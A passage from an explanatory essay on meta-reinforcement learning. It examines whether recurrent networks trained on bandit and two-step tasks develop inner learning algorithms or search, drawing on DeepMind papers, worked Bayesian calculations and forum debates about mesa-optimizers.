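In 2016 they therefore listed the reward and action inputs as one of the method's three ingredients, along with related tasks and a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. In 2018, Wang and colleagues included these inputs in their assumption about the prefrontal network's connections, and noted that the effect appears only when the inputs carry this information. Botvinick omitted the inputs from the three conditions he gave on the podcast, and Scholl omitted them from his summary. Someone who applied the podcast's list to bandits could meet all three conditions and get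 no inner learning.

No player can learn which button is better without finding out what the buttons deliver, so the network's failure without the reward input doesn't show that the effect is fragile. With independent arms, a player who never sees the results will earn an average of one sixth of a reward less per press than one who always presses the better button, or about 17 less over a hundred presses, whatever the strategy, so the network was doing as well as it could without that input.

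Wang and colleagues point out that the information could come from anything closely tied to reward, such as the taste of juice, instead of a number labeled "reward". They also replaced the reward input with the prediction error and got comparable behavior in simulations 1 to 5. In many realistic tasks, an agent can observe the outcome directly. For example, a robot that drops a cup can see this in its camera image. So the missing condition is easy to meet, and a developer could meet it without noticing.

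### Is it really unavoidable?

Botvinick's strongest claim was that nobody can stop the effect once the conditions hold. The published results are more mixed, partly because the researchers selected which networks to show.

The 2016 bandit plots show only the best five of 100 training runs. Wang and colleagues chose the five on one half of the test episodes and plotted their performance on the other half, so the good scores weren't just luck. The plots are therefore reliable evidence of what the method can achieve with well-chosen settings. But they don't show how the other 95 runs did, and the claim that "you can't avoid this" covers those runs too.

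For the Harlow test in 2016, the researchers took the best settings they had found and trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The highest possible performance was reached by 26 percent of the networks with one recurrent layer and 43 percent of those with two. In the 2018 version, which used one layer, 14 of 50 networks (28 percent) succeeded. The learning curves in the 2018 paper average only those 14.

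The other 36 networks may still have learned something. A network that fell short of the maximum might never have learned to aim, or it might have chosen the right picture most of the time but not always. Some may also have run out of time. Among the successful networks, the climb from just above chance to top performance took anywhere from 1,500 to 82,760 episodes, and training ended at around 100,000, so a slightly slower network would have counted as a failure. The 28 percent figure therefore measures how often training fully succeeded within a certain time, on a task that also required vision and aiming.

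The effect was much more dependable on easier tasks. For most of the other simulations, Wang and colleagues trained eight networks with different starting points and reported very similar results. They used settings that had worked in related studies, with minor adjustments to make the training robust.

Difficulty also mattered in the RL² experiments. Duan and colleagues tested networks on small random worlds with ten situations and five possible actions in each. With ten rounds to explore a world, a network earned an average reward of 156, against 150 for the best human-designed method. With a hundred rounds, it earned 1,914, against 1,974. Duan and colleagues suspected that the longer problem was harder for the outer algorithm to solve. Inner learning appeared in both cases, but its quality depended on how well the outer algorithm could train the network.

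A change to Botvinick's box example shows that the three conditions can hold without producing any inner learning. Suppose there are only ten boxes, each with a different number that the network can see. The network still has memory, trains by reinforcement learning and faces related tasks. But it can now store the better button for each number in its weights, so it no longer needs to test the buttons. The network couldn't do this in DeepMind's bandit tasks, because nothing visible at the start of an episode distinguished one box from another.

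### When networks memorize instead

Researchers have since studied this choice between learning and memorizing in transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3. They call the first option in-context learning, which means that a model gets better at a task by using information in its input while its weights stay frozen. These experiments used supervised training, so they are only indirect evidence about Botvinick's claim, but they show how much can depend on the training tasks.

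In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from a set of images by randomly mixing the pixels and reassigning the labels. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, but networks trained on enough tasks could learn new ones from the examples in their input. The amount of memory available while working through a task mattered more than the number of parameters.

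Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Their tasks were linear rules with hidden coefficients, much like the y = ax example. When the number of training tasks was below the threshold, a network treated every new problem as if it had to be one of those tasks. This is task location, recognizing which already learned task one is facing. Above the threshold, the network could work out rules that were not in its training data.

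By that standard, one of DeepMind's own bandit games had very little diversity. The medium game with linked arms has only two tasks, one for each position of the better arm. The network has to use the results of its presses to find out which task it is in, so it is almost bound to adapt and improve during the episode. But it doesn't need to learn anything new, because it is only choosing between two possibilities it knows from training.

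In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data that allowed them to use either the examples in their input or information stored in their weights. The networks first learned to use the examples, but later came to rely on their weights. The same network would therefore have supported Botvinick's claim if tested halfway through training, but counted against it if tested at the end.

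More recent work tries to predict these changes. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that the competing strategies share parts of the network, so that one helps the other to develop before displacing it. They used this finding to identify a training setup in which in-context learning lasted. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the network's choice of strategy as a balance between a strategy's fit to the training data and its complexity. On both accounts, the network's final strategy depends on the data and the length of training, which developers can change. "You can't stop it" is too strong as a general rule. It holds up best for simple tasks where the network starts without knowing which task it has, receives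 the results of its actions as input, and trains for long enough.

### A learning rule as the explicit target

DeepMind researchers have also pursued the engineered kind of meta-learning that Botvinick contrasted with meta-RL. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh and colleagues (2025) set up a search for a better outer algorithm. Lehman (2025) notes in a commentary on the paper that designing such algorithms had until then been mainly a job for human programmers.

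In their system, one network acts as the learning rule. It receives a record of what an agent did and what reward followed, and it produces targets that determine how the agent's weights change. The search adjusts this rule network so that agents trained with it earn more reward. The resulting rule did better on a standard set of Atari games than the rules people had designed, and it also worked in games not used in the search.

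In meta-RL, by contrast, the outer algorithm adjusts a network that plays the game, and whatever learning rule that network contains is mixed up with everything else it does. Nobody can take the rule out of a trained bandit player and use it to train a different agent. Oh and colleagues could do this with their rule because they had put it in a separate network and optimized its quality directly. No human wrote their rule either, but it came from a large, deliberate search for learning algorithms, so the lack of a human author isn't enough to make an algorithm spontaneous.

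## Why does reinforcement learning theory predict the result?

Whether or not Botvinick's group first came across the effect by accident, Shah argued that anyone who knew the basics of reinforcement learning could have predicted it. When Scholl asked for clarification, Shah replied with a short list of claims. The core of it is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the bandit tasks, the best policy has to keep track of past rewards and use them to choose the next press.
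2. Training a network on a task by reinforcement learning usually produces a policy close to the best one for that task.
3. So a network trained on bandits should end up trying the arms, keeping track of what they deliver and settling on the better one.

Shah thought both premises required only basic knowledge of the field. Neither premise is about how the network works internally, so the argument doesn't establish whether the network searches for good actions or follows a simpler rule.

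### Acting on what the agent can't see

The first premise comes from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, so good choices depend on past observations. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) defines a POMDP by its hidden states, the available actions, the rewards, the chance that each action changes the hidden state, and the chance of each observation. In the box with two buttons, the hidden state is the pair of reward probabilities, which stays the same throughout an episode. The player learns about it only from whether sweets come out.

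A player who could see the reward probabilities could press the better button without any memory. When the probabilities are hidden, the third press on one box looks the same as the third press on another, even if the right choice is different. Only the earlier presses and their results distinguish the two boxes, so the best policy must depend on them. A network with such a policy will play better late in an episode than early on, even though its weights are frozen.

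Shah compared the network that plays bandit problems with one that plays the video game Pong. The Pong network moves its paddle to meet the ball, so its behavior changes with what it observes while its weights stay the same, and nobody is surprised. According to Shah, the bandit network does the same thing, but people call it learning because researchers have long studied bandit problems and call the methods for solving them learning algorithms. In other tasks, they would say that the policy adapts to its observations.

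In Pong, the last few frames show where the ball is and which way it is moving. The bandit player has to combine evidence from the whole episode into something it can act on, a difference the comparison leaves out. Scholl and Botvinick were referring to this process when they spoke of an inner algorithm, and Shah didn't deny that it happens. Shah had at first doubted Demski's statement that the network goes on learning in its activations, but later accepted it in a reply to Scholl. Shah also accepted that one can reasonably describe the network either as responding to observations or as containing a separate learning algorithm. They still disagreed about whether any of this was surprising.

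### Two linked arms, worked out by hand

DeepMind's medium game, in which the linked arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, is simple enough to solve exactly. For a player without memory, either arm pays 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 per press on average, so the player's average earnings are the same however it divides its presses between the arms.

A player with memory can use Bayes' rule. For each possibility, the player multiplies its current probability by the chance of the latest outcome if that possibility were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first press is on the left and pays:

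- Left arm better: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375
- Right arm better: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.75 that the left arm is better. If the player presses left again, the expected reward is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If the first press had failed, the same calculation would have given a probability of 0.75 that the right arm is better, and the player would have switched. The expected reward from the second press is therefore 0.625 in either case.

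The third press has no higher expected reward than the second. With probability 0.625, the second outcome points to the same arm as the first, which raises the probability that this arm is better to 0.9 and the expected reward to 0.7. With probability 0.375, the two outcomes point to different arms and the expected reward returns to 0.5. The average is 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625. The expected reward doesn't rise because the second outcome can confirm the player's choice or leave the two arms equally likely to be better, but it can't yet give the player a reason to prefer the other arm.

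By the fourth press, three outcomes are in. They all point the same way with probability 28/64, which makes the favored arm better with probability 27/28 and gives an expected reward of 0.732. Otherwise they split two to one, and the expected reward is 0.625. The average is 0.672. The same method gives the later values:

| Press | Chance of choosing the better arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
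| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.672 |
| 6 | 0.896 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.726 |

The expected reward approaches 0.75, which is what a player who knew the better arm from the start would earn. Over a hundred presses, the player with memory chooses the worse arm only about twice on average, for a regret of about 1, compared with 25 for the player without memory.

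To play this well, the player doesn't need to remember the sequence of presses. A reward on the left is three times as likely if the left arm is better, and so is a failure on the right. A failure on the left and a reward on the right are equally strong evidence for the right arm. The player can therefore keep one running count, d, adding 1 for each outcome that favors the left arm and subtracting 1 for each that favors the right. The probability that the left arm is better is

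b = 3^d / (1 + 3^d),

which is 0.75 when d is 1, 0.9 when d is 2 and 0.964 when d is 3. Two rewards and one failure on the left bring the count to 1. A single failure on the right does too, and the best next press is the same in both cases. The count is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the next decision. A single memory unit that adds each new input to its old value could hold it, and DeepMind's network had 48 units.

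### When gathering information has a price

In the linked game, both arms are equally informative. If the left arm is better, the count goes up with probability 0.75 whichever arm the player presses, because the left arm pays as often as the right arm fails. The player can therefore always press the arm that looks better, without giving up reward to get information. Wang and colleagues noted that their agents could exploit the link between the arms in this way.

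When the arms are independent, pressing one gives no information about the other. The player has to remember four numbers, the successes and failures on each arm, and sometimes the best choice is the arm that looks worse. Suppose the left arm has given a reward on five of nine presses, the right arm is untested and two presses remain. If all reward probabilities were equally likely at the start, an arm with s successes in n presses has an expected reward of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.545 for the left arm and 0.5 for the right. A player who presses left and then chooses whichever arm looks better expects a total reward of 1.091. Pressing right first raises the expected total to 1.106. If the right arm gives a reward, its expected reward on the next press rises to 0.667. If it doesn't, the player can go back to the left arm.

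Shah's description of a network that first explores and then exploits fits this game well. In the linked game, the first premise still holds because the player has to use past rewards, but a network can play perfectly without ever giving up expected reward to explore. Good play in that game is evidence that the network tracks past rewards, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned a strategy for exploration.

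### Bayesian inference compiled in advance

A player could also choose each press by considering every possible sequence of later presses and outcomes. Each press has two choices and two outcomes, so looking ten presses ahead means considering 4¹⁰ sequences, or just over a million. In the linked game, the player with the running count does equally well by adding or subtracting 1 and checking whether the total is above or below zero.

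Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* presents meta-RL as a way of replacing the long calculation with a short one. Gwern borrows a comparison from Michael Duff's 2002 work on optimal learning, which likened the slow calculation of an optimal learning strategy to compiling a program that an agent can then load and run. Training does the slow calculation over many episodes, and the finished network responds almost by reflex. Gwern calls this computation amortized rather than cached because the network stores an efficient procedure for finding answers instead of the answers themselves. In the essay's example, a network learns a T-shaped maze in which the reward occasionally moves from one arm to the other. Instead of reasoning through every possibility, the network might count recent failures and switch arms after a certain number.

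Ortega and colleagues explained in 2019 why training should lead these networks toward Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs it into them. The outer algorithm is designed to maximize average reward over tasks that the researchers draw at random from some distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy is, by definition, the one with the highest average reward over that distribution, so it is also the target of training. A network that reaches it will act as if it had begun each episode with accurate beliefs about how common each kind of box is and had updated them correctly after every press.

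Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) explain the argument with an example in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*. A biologist has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose average lengths vary between species around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule then gives a best estimate of about 13.8 cm, slightly below the measured average of 14.3 cm because species that large are uncommon. A theorem from 1975 shows that no method assigns a higher log probability to the actual lengths, averaged over all species, than Bayesian prediction does. Training a network to improve this score across many invented species should therefore push it toward the Bayesian answers. Binz and colleagues trained such a network, and its predictions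 closely resembled the Bayesian ones.

### Tests against optimal players

In October 2020, two months after the forum debate, a DeepMind team published a direct test of the theory, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020). The team chose 14 tasks for which they could calculate optimal play. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the next toss of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks and compared them with the optimal player over 500 episodes.

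The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal players. The ten networks for each task differed early in training but ended up behaving very similarly. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that could see only a limited number of recent steps. When that number was small, the networks did much worse, as the first premise implies.

The "optimal" player for the bandits used the Gittins index. Each reward counted for 5 percent less than the one before, as the method requires, but the games stopped after 20 presses, so the benchmark may have been slightly below the true optimum.

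The team then gave a trained network and the optimal player the same inputs, recorded the internal state of each, and trained another network to translate between the two. If a player's outputs stay the same when a translated state replaces the original, the translation has kept everything the outputs depend on. Translating the trained network's activations into the optimal player's statistics worked well, but in the other direction the outputs didn't always match.

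Mikulik and colleagues suspected that the networks were storing more information than they needed. The optimal coin predictor reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the totals matter. A trained network may reach different states, since its training doesn't reward discarding the order. Its activations would then hold a sufficient statistic but not the smallest possible one.

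Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the bandit tasks the activations of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate into the optimal statistics as those of trained networks. A large random network gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, so the information is present even if the network doesn't use it. The networks' outputs are better evidence of what training achieved.

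Later work extended this account to harder conditions. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) covers data whose statistics change abruptly, and again describes networks with frozen weights that adapt through sufficient statistics in their activations. Kuo and colleagues repeated the comparison with optimal players on six kinds of task. Standard meta-RL earned nearly optimal reward on most of them, including bandits whose arms changed during the episode, but its activations again differed from the minimal statistics.

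It fell short on two tasks. One was DeepMind's eleven-arm game, in which one arm reveals which of the others is best, run without the separate input for each possible reward. The network learned to press the informative arm first but didn't use the clue consistently.

The other was the hardest version of a task called Tiger. One of two doors hides a treasure that adds 10 to the player's reward, and the other hides a tiger that subtracts 100. Listening subtracts 1 and gives an unreliable hint. If hints are right 70 percent of the time and the tiger stays put, opening a door has a positive expected reward only when the hints in its favor outnumber those against it by at least three. In the hardest version the tiger also moves, so old hints go out of date. Kuo and colleagues trained a second, very similar network to predict its next observation and reward as well as to earn reward, and it came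 close to optimal play on both tasks. The standard network therefore seems to have fallen short because it was trained on reward alone, not because it lacked memory.

Another recent result is harder to reconcile with the theory. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes a network trained on three-armed bandits with no special incentive to explore. It earned more than Thompson sampling, which fits Shah's argument. But the network still explored, with little loss of performance, when its training gave no credit for rewards in later rounds. Exploring gains nothing for an agent trained only to maximize its immediate reward, so an optimal policy can't fully explain why the network explored.

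### Why do the activations do the learning?

Demski found it odd that an inner learner should appear at all. The outer algorithm already estimates values and uses them to improve the policy, so why would training build something similar inside the network? Demski suggested two possible reasons:

- Rewards may be so rare that the outer algorithm learns slowly. An inner learner with its own reward signal could get feedback sooner.
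- The outer algorithm's learning rate may be too low or too inflexible. An inner learner could adjust its rate to the situation.

Rare rewards can't explain the bandit results, because the player gets feedback after every press. The learning rate is a better candidate, and DeepMind's networks learned faster in the volatile game. But adjusting a learning rate is only one thing an inner learner can do, and keeping the running count in the linked game doesn't require it.

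Hubinger proposed a third reason, which is that the outer algorithm changes the weights only after the agent has acted. If good play on the fortieth press depends on the previous 39, the network itself has to learn from those presses. A commenter objected that an outer algorithm could update the weights after every press. Hubinger replied that each update would still come after the action and its reward.

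The objector agreed, but said the same is true of activations. What happens on one press can affect only later presses, and by then the outer algorithm could have made an equivalent change to the weights. Timing would give activations an advantage only for learning that happens within a single step. Hubinger gave language modeling as an example, since a model has to work out from a prompt what the prompt's writer is trying to do. The objector accepted that this was learning in the everyday sense, but not that it required an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

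Hubinger's argument describes DeepMind's bandit training, in which the outer algorithm worked through a whole episode at a time. But inner learning doesn't depend on using whole episodes. In the bandit experiments of Mikulik and colleagues, the outer algorithm worked through five presses at a time, a quarter of an episode, and the networks still learned to adapt.

The objector instead preferred the explanation that gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of events within an episode. For example, suppose a player's choice depends on one weight, θ, and the player presses left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50 percent when θ is 0. The player presses left and gets a reward of 1 when the critic had predicted 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.001, which Wang and colleagues used in some of their bandit experiments, the simplest kind of policy update raises θ by 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 =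 0.00025. The probability of pressing left rises to 50.006 percent. In the linked game, the player with the running count would now press left with certainty.

Raising the learning rate would speed this up, but the network's weights also hold what it has learned about boxes in general, and large changes in response to one box could damage that. Activations can change as much as necessary and then reset for the next episode. This limitation comes from ordinary training rather than from weights themselves. For example, a method called MAML trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps are enough to adapt it to a new task.

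The variety of tasks also matters. A weight change that favors the left arm helps on half the boxes and hurts on the other half, so over many episodes such changes tend to cancel out. Changes that make the network stay with whichever arm has the better record help on all the boxes, so they add up. The outer algorithm can therefore build a good tracker from many small updates, even though each one is almost useless for the box that prompted it.

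Gwern's answer to the puzzle was that an algorithm for a narrow class of problems can be much more efficient than a general one. A program that plays only tic-tac-toe needs far less computation than one that could learn any game. Gwern's main example was Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand. A general reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trained a recurrent network to control many variants of the hand, and the network learned to adapt to each variant as it went along. Gwern guessed that the network adapted several orders of magnitude faster than PPO could train a network on each variant directly. But the network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, which PPO could still train a network to play.

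The running count is specialized in the same way. It treats every reward from one arm as evidence against the other, which is correct only if the arms are linked. Suppose the arms are independent and give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. A player using this count who starts on the 0.6 arm will usually get a reward, infer that the other arm is poor, and may never try it. The inner algorithm can learn faster than the outer one because it assumes what all its training tasks had in common.

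### Does training usually find the best policy?

Shah's second premise is easier to dispute than the first. A forum member called Pongo objected that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy. Shah acknowledged that the premise had many caveats but didn't consider them particularly relevant here.

Good evidence supports Pongo's point. Only 14 of DeepMind's 50 networks succeeded in the 2018 version of Harlow's test, and Kuo and colleagues found failures on tasks that a very similar network could solve. Binz and colleagues knew of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the optimum, although they noted that it often comes close in practice. Mikulik and colleagues limited their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training converges to it.

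For the bandits, however, Shah's conclusion doesn't require optimal play. No player can average more than 0.5 per press in the linked game without using past rewards, so even a mediocre network that averages 0.6 must be tracking rewards in some form. Imperfect training makes the inner learning worse but doesn't remove it, unless the network never does better than chance.

Shah's argument can't guarantee that training will get that far. In 2015, someone could have accepted the first premise and still doubted that model-free training would teach a network to use its memory effectively across a hundred presses. Theory alone predicts only that if the network does well on new boxes, it will be because it tracks their rewards. Predicting that the network will do well also relies on experience of how well such training works, and researchers had much more of that experience by 2020 than when DeepMind's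 first experiments began.

### If theory predicts it, why were experts surprised?

Scholl objected that if the result follows from basic theory, it is strange that specialists reported being surprised by it. Shah had suggested that they might not have been very familiar with AI, since the 2018 paper was mainly about neuroscience. Scholl looked up their publications and found this implausible. Most of the co-authors had trained as neuroscientists, but a few had computer science degrees, and all but one had already co-written papers on machine learning.

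The group's own work supports Scholl on this. In 2016, Wang and colleagues explained that their trained agent can adapt to a new task because its policy depends on the history, which is essentially Shah's first premise. Without the reward input, the network played at chance level, which they said was to be expected. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick also co-authored the 2019 report by Ortega and colleagues, which explains why such training leads toward Bayes-optimal play. By the time Botvinick spoke on the podcast, the group had published a more complete version of Shah's argument than Shah gave on the forum.

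So Shah was probably wrong about why the researchers were surprised, but this gives little reason to doubt that the theory predicts the result. Botvinick was recalling a first reaction from years earlier, and people often fail to connect things they already know. Another commenter made a similar point in defense of the forum's readers, saying that many machine learning experts have worked little with reinforcement learning and may never have connected its basic theory with the rest of what they know.

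The researchers may also have been surprised by how well the training worked rather than by the kind of policy it produced. Botvinick's remark that the effect "seemed almost magical" is consistent with both, but only surprise at the kind of policy would count against Shah's claim that theory makes it obvious.

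## Did the trained network search, or follow a simpler rule?

Theory can predict that a well-trained network will do well on bandit tasks without predicting how it chooses each press. The network might compare possible presses and their consequences, or it might apply a stored rule to information in its memory. Only a network that compares options could be a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition.

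Nevan Wichers commented under Scholl's post that a fixed rule, such as mostly repeating whatever was recently rewarded and occasionally trying something else, could produce the behavior, and that a network following it would not be comparing possible actions at all. Gwern replied that the networks perform better than such a rule would.

Gwern was right about the performance. The simplest version of the rule is to stay after a reward and switch after a failure. In the linked game with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a player following it has a 75 percent chance of choosing the better arm on the second press, and the chance stays there. The player's regret over a hundred presses is about 12.6, compared with about 1 for the best possible player and 25 for random pressing.

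A more flexible version keeps a running estimate for each arm and updates it with a fixed learning rate. In 2016, Wang and colleagues tested this version on bandits whose reward probabilities changed during the episode, using the learning rate that worked best on average, 0.5. The trained network still had lower regret.

But a better score doesn't imply search. In the linked game, a player can do as well as possible by keeping a running count, which only takes adding and subtracting 1. Gwern's own description of these networks, as efficient procedures that training compiles in advance, doesn't involve search at the moment of choice either. The network's scores are evidence against the crude rule that Wichers suggested, but not against Wichers's main point, since the network could be following a better rule.

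### A task designed to detect planning

In reply to Shah, Scholl pointed to stronger evidence than the bandit experiments. The researchers had also tested the network on the two-step task, in an experiment designed to tell model-free from model-based behavior. Neuroscientists developed the task for people and later adapted it for animals.

In the 2018 version, which Wang and colleagues call simulation 4, each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A1 and A2, neither of which gives a reward directly. A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to state S2 with probability 0.2, while A2 has the opposite probabilities. One state then gives a reward with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. Before each trial there is a 2.5 percent chance that the states swap reward probabilities, and the player can discover a swap only from the results. The 0.8 and 0.2 probabilities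 never change.

Trials with an unlikely transition best distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the player picks A1, makes the unlikely transition to S2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner strengthens the action that preceded the reward, so it becomes more likely to pick A1 again. A model-based learner takes into account that A2 usually leads to S2, where the reward was, so it switches to A2.

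Switching is much the better choice. If the player had no idea beforehand which state was better, the reward raises the probability that it is S2 to 0.9. The expected reward in S2 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and in S1 it is 0.18. Leaving aside the small chance of a swap, the two actions are worth

- A1: 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.308
- A2: 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.692

Wang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 more episodes. The networks repeated or switched their choices as a purely model-based learner would. People in an earlier experiment had shown a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior.

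The researchers then calculated the network's prediction errors from its value estimates at each step and compared them with the errors from a model-free algorithm and a model-based one run on the same trials. They measured the match with r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. For one trained network over 30 episodes, the model-based errors gave an r² of 0.89. The model-free errors partly overlap with the model-based ones, so the researchers removed the overlap and tested what was left, which gave an r² of 0.00000058. The network's value estimates showed no trace of model-free learning, even though a model-free algorithm had trained the network.

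### Where Scholl's quotations came from

In the reply to Shah, Scholl attributed several quotations to OpenAI, as support from a second laboratory. The one about learning in hidden activations does come from OpenAI's RL² paper. But the passage that calls the inner algorithm a "full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm" and the passage about a model-based system that plans by looking ahead both come from DeepMind's 2016 paper. The RL² paper has no two-step experiment. The 2016 paper came from Botvinick's group, which also produced the prefrontal result two years later.

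The 2016 paper also weakens Scholl's argument, because Wang and colleagues doubted that its passage on planning described their network. Scholl asked Shah whether that passage sounded like a description of search. It does, but its purpose is to explain the two kinds of learning that the task can distinguish, model-based and model-free. Wang and colleagues reported that the network's choices fit the model-based pattern in a version of the task with transition probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In their conclusion, however, they noted that a model-free system can produce the same choices if it represents its situation in a suitable way, and added that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

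### Habits that look like plans

Their doubt came from a study of the task. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated several kinds of player on two versions of it in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). Their simplified version is very close to DeepMind's 2018 version, with the same transition probabilities, no choice in the second step, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that occasionally swap.

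Akam and colleagues found a problem with the usual analysis, which measures how often a player repeats its first choice after each kind of trial. On the simplified task, this measure made a purely model-free learner look partly model-based. A player who picks the right action usually makes the common transition and gets a reward, or makes the rare one and gets nothing. Such a player also tends to have a strong preference for that action already, so it will probably repeat it whatever happens. The analysis then attributes the repeated choice to the latest trial instead of the existing preference. They confirmed that a known correction solves this problem. The problem is unlikely to explain DeepMind's result anyway, since an ordinary model-free learner would have left traces in the prediction errors.

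Their other finding is harder to dismiss. A player can treat the last result as a signal, like a traffic light, and learn by trial and error what to do after each one. Akam and colleagues call this strategy reward-as-cue. It needs only four entries, shown here for a player who has just chosen A1 and, in the planner's case, was undecided before the trial:

| Result after choosing A1 | Model-free learner | Planner | Reward-as-cue rule |
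|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in S1 | Favors A1 | A1 | A1 |
| No reward in S1 | Favors A2 | A2 | A2 |
| Reward in S2 | Favors A1 | A2 | A2 |
| No reward in S2 | Favors A2 | A1 | A1 |

The rule makes the same choices as the planner without containing any transition probabilities. In DeepMind's version of the task, the rule would pick the right action about 88 percent of the time and earn an average of about 0.68 rewards per trial. Choosing at random would earn 0.5, and a player who always knew the better state would earn 0.74.

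Wang and colleagues took precautions against this kind of imitation in 2018. They used an analysis, taken from an experiment on rats, that measures the influence of each of the last five trials. They reported that the rats' pattern rules out a model-free alternative. The networks' pattern was similar. A rule with four entries uses only the latest trial, so it can't explain an influence that goes back several trials.

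However, Akam and colleagues also simulated a player with a longer memory. This "latent-state" player uses its results to estimate which of the two states is currently better, then follows a fixed rule for which action to prefer given that estimate. It doesn't look ahead, but its behavior was very similar to a model-based player's. Its estimate retains evidence from earlier trials, so its choices should show an influence going back five trials.

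### A planner and a rule that always agree

The arithmetic of the task shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. Let b be the probability that S1 is the better state. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8b in S1 and 0.9 − 0.8b in S2. A planner weights these by the transition probabilities:

- A1: 0.8(0.1 + 0.8b) + 0.2(0.9 − 0.8b) = 0.26 + 0.48b
- A2: 0.2(0.1 + 0.8b) + 0.8(0.9 − 0.8b) = 0.74 − 0.48b

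A1 is worth more exactly when b is above one half, so a planner that does this calculation on every trial will always make the same choice as a player who follows the rule "choose A1 if S1 is probably better". The transition probabilities were the same in every training episode, so training could build their effect into the weights. Exploring has no benefit either, because a result in either state is equally informative about which one is better. The simple rule is therefore optimal, and a network that played close to optimally would follow it whether or not it planned.

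The same reasoning applies to the r² of 0.89. The model-based algorithm in that comparison keeps a belief about which state is better, updates it after each result and uses it to calculate expected rewards. A network could keep the same belief but store the straight-line relationship between b and expected reward in its weights, and its prediction errors would match the algorithm's just as closely. The fit is good evidence that the network tracked the hidden state, but it can't show that the network used the transition probabilities to look ahead before choosing.

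Another simulation in the 2018 paper, the game with two cues (simulation 3), gives some evidence of such tracking inside a network. Wang and colleagues plotted the network's activity at the start of each trial and found that it represented which cue currently led to reward. After the cues swapped roles, the activity abruptly changed to represent the other one.

In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) tested the rival explanations directly on the two-step task. They trained their own recurrent networks and fitted four families of algorithm to the networks' choices: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state family's predicted choice probabilities agreed with the networks' trial by trial. Further training brought the networks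 closer to the latent-state pattern.

Ji-An and Mattar could separate two families that make identical choices in the calculation above, probably because "model-based" covers different algorithms. The model-based player of Akam and colleagues learns a separate value for each second-step state, so a reward in S2 doesn't change its estimate of S1. DeepMind's comparison algorithm tracks a single belief about both states, as a latent-state player does. If Ji-An and Mattar used separate values, their result shows that the networks had learned how the two states are linked, but it doesn't rule out that the networks also looked ahead.

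In a task this small, it is unclear what should count as search. A network that scores A1 and A2 and favors the higher-scoring option is, in a very loose sense, searching over two options. By the measure of Hubinger and colleagues, it is doing at most one bit of optimization. Scholl joked about being a "search panpsychist", who sees search in many places where others see only piles of thermostats. Shah replied that on such a broad meaning, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. An experiment could not then count as evidence that such systems become mesa-optimizers.

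Experimenters can change the task so that the simple rule fails more often. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the transition probabilities also reverse occasionally, so that A1 starts leading mostly to S2. A fixed preference for A1 whenever S1 is better then fails about half the time. This change should work well with animals, but a network with a million practice trials could probably adapt by tracking both which state is better and whether the transitions are reversed, and storing a preference for each of the four combinations.

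### Finding the way through a maze

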